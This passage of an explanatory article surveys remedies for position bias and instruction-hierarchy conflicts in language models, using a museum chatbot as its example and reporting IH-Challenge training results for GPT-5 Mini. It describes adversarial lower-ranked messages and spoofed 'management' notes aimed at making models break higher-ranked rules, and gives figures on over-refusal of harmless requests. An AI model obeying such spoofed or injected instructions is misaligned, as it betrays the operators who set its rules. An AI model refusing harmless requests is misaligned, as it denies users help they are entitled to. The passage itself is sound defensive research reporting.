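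Li and colleagues also tried SEKA on the task from *Lost in the Middle*, where the answer is in one of 30 passages. Highlighting only the middle passages inverted the usual U-shaped curve, so the model did best when the answer was in the middle. Highlighting all the passages slightly deepened the usual dip in the middle. This is direct evidence that emphasising everything can leave a position effect in place, though the task tests finding facts rather than following instructions.

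The researchers could flatten the curve with little loss at either end by adjusting how many heads they steered. But they had to know in advance which passages were at a disadvantage, and the best number of heads may depend on the size of the model. A museum that wanted to apply this method to a list of rules would first have to measure which positions its model underweights.

### Subtracting the effect of position

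An earlier method dealt with position itself. As Li and colleagues describe it, *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much attention a position gets regardless of what is written there, and subtracted that baseline:

calibrated attention = original attention − baseline for that position

Suppose a passage at the start of a prompt gets 7% of the attention and one in the middle gets 5%. If irrelevant text in the same places would get 6% and 2%, that much of the attention is due to position. Subtracting it gives calibrated values of 1% and 3%, so the passage in the middle now counts for more.

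This comes closer to removing a bias than boosting does, because nobody has to choose which passage to emphasise. Like PASTA, it requires the full table of attention weights. It could also remove too much if someone applied it to instructions. When a visitor changes his mind, the model should favour his new request because it came later, but a baseline based only on position can't distinguish that case from a list in arbitrary order.

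### Marking the source of every token

The remaining remedies change the model itself. In most models, a message's role appears only in the markers around it, so a word in the middle of a long system message looks the same as that word in a user message until attention brings in information from the marker. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving every token a sign of its source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the method as learning a separate vector for each role and adding it to the vector for each token:

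input for a token = vector for the word + vector for the role

The word "paragraph" then has one input vector when the museum writes it and another when a visitor does. A visitor who types "Note from the museum's management" can't change the second part of the vector, because the software sets it from the writer's real role.

Role vectors make an instruction's source easier to detect, but the model still has to learn in training how to rank the sources. They also can't correct an order effect within one message, since all the museum's rules carry the same role vector. Geng and colleagues suggest marking each token with its priority, which could distinguish two rules in one message if the museum ranked them.

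### Training on conflicts

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy. They define correct behavior as narrowing down the set of all possible replies one role at a time, from highest to lowest. At each step, the model keeps only the replies that satisfy that role's instructions, unless none would be left, in which case it ignores those instructions.

Taken literally, this rule treats all of a role's instructions as a block, so the museum's 100-word limit would override the visitor's request for a numbered list as well as his request for 300 words. Applying the rule to one instruction at a time would let him keep the list, as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires.

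The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. Each task had a higher-ranked instruction, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, and a slot for a lower-ranked message. A second model wrote that message to try to make GPT-5 Mini break the higher-ranked instruction, tested it, and revised it several times. As GPT-5 Mini improved, the attacks had to become harder to resist.

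A short program checked each reply. The researchers kept the tasks easy so that failures would come from following the wrong source, not from difficulty. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as revealing a password that the system message said wasn't confidential, and counted refusing them as a failure.

The results before and after training were:

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
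|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked instruction held, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user, long conversations | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user, long conversations | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer, long conversations | 86% | 86% |
| Difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Preferred to OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chats | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

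The trained model also did better on kinds of conflict that weren't in its training, and it was better at resisting people who were paid to make it break its rules. These people succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. When the trained model also checked each reply before release, they succeeded on 7.1%.

The last two rows show the downside of the training. OpenAI's summary says that the trained model "maintains overall usefulness", which is fair for the science questions, but people using it for ordinary tasks would probably like its replies somewhat less. This is possibly because the program rewarded a reply for satisfying the higher-ranked instruction and didn't check whether it met the user's other requests. The training also included some ordinary tasks to limit the damage.

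The harmless requests were essential. Without them, the average for higher-ranked instructions was slightly better, at 95.7%, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have left them out. But the score for answering requests that the model had no reason to refuse fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Training also changed how well other remedies worked. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one made the original GPT-5 Mini more reliable, with a small loss of general ability. After training, such additions helped little, reduced general ability more, and sometimes made the model less reliable. So if the museum switches models, a reminder that helped the old one may be worth removing.

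Less extensive training has had weaker results. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 examples of conflicts mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples. They trained it on four kinds of conflict at a time and tested it on the other two, and the gains were inconsistent.

### Training against order effects

A model can pass most tests of the instruction hierarchy by favouring the first message, because the system message normally comes first. IH-Challenge scores measure how often a model followed the higher-ranked instruction, but they can't show whether it would have followed that instruction in a different position. Llama 3 8B learned this kind of shortcut in the experiments on role separation.

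Training could discourage the shortcut by varying everything except the feature that should decide the outcome. When sources conflict, training could vary the position, wording and length of the higher-ranked instruction while keeping its role the same. For a list of compatible rules, training could show the model the same list in many orders and reward it only for how many rules it follows. Putting hard rules first wouldn't be enough, because models follow some constraints better in that order and others worse.

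Programs can now produce such examples easily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts with two instructions for processing a text and runs a short program for each to produce a reply that follows it. The model then learns which of the two replies to prefer. The same replies could be used with the instructions in either order and with either one ranked higher, changing only which reply is preferred. A model that always followed whichever instruction came first would then be wrong half the time.
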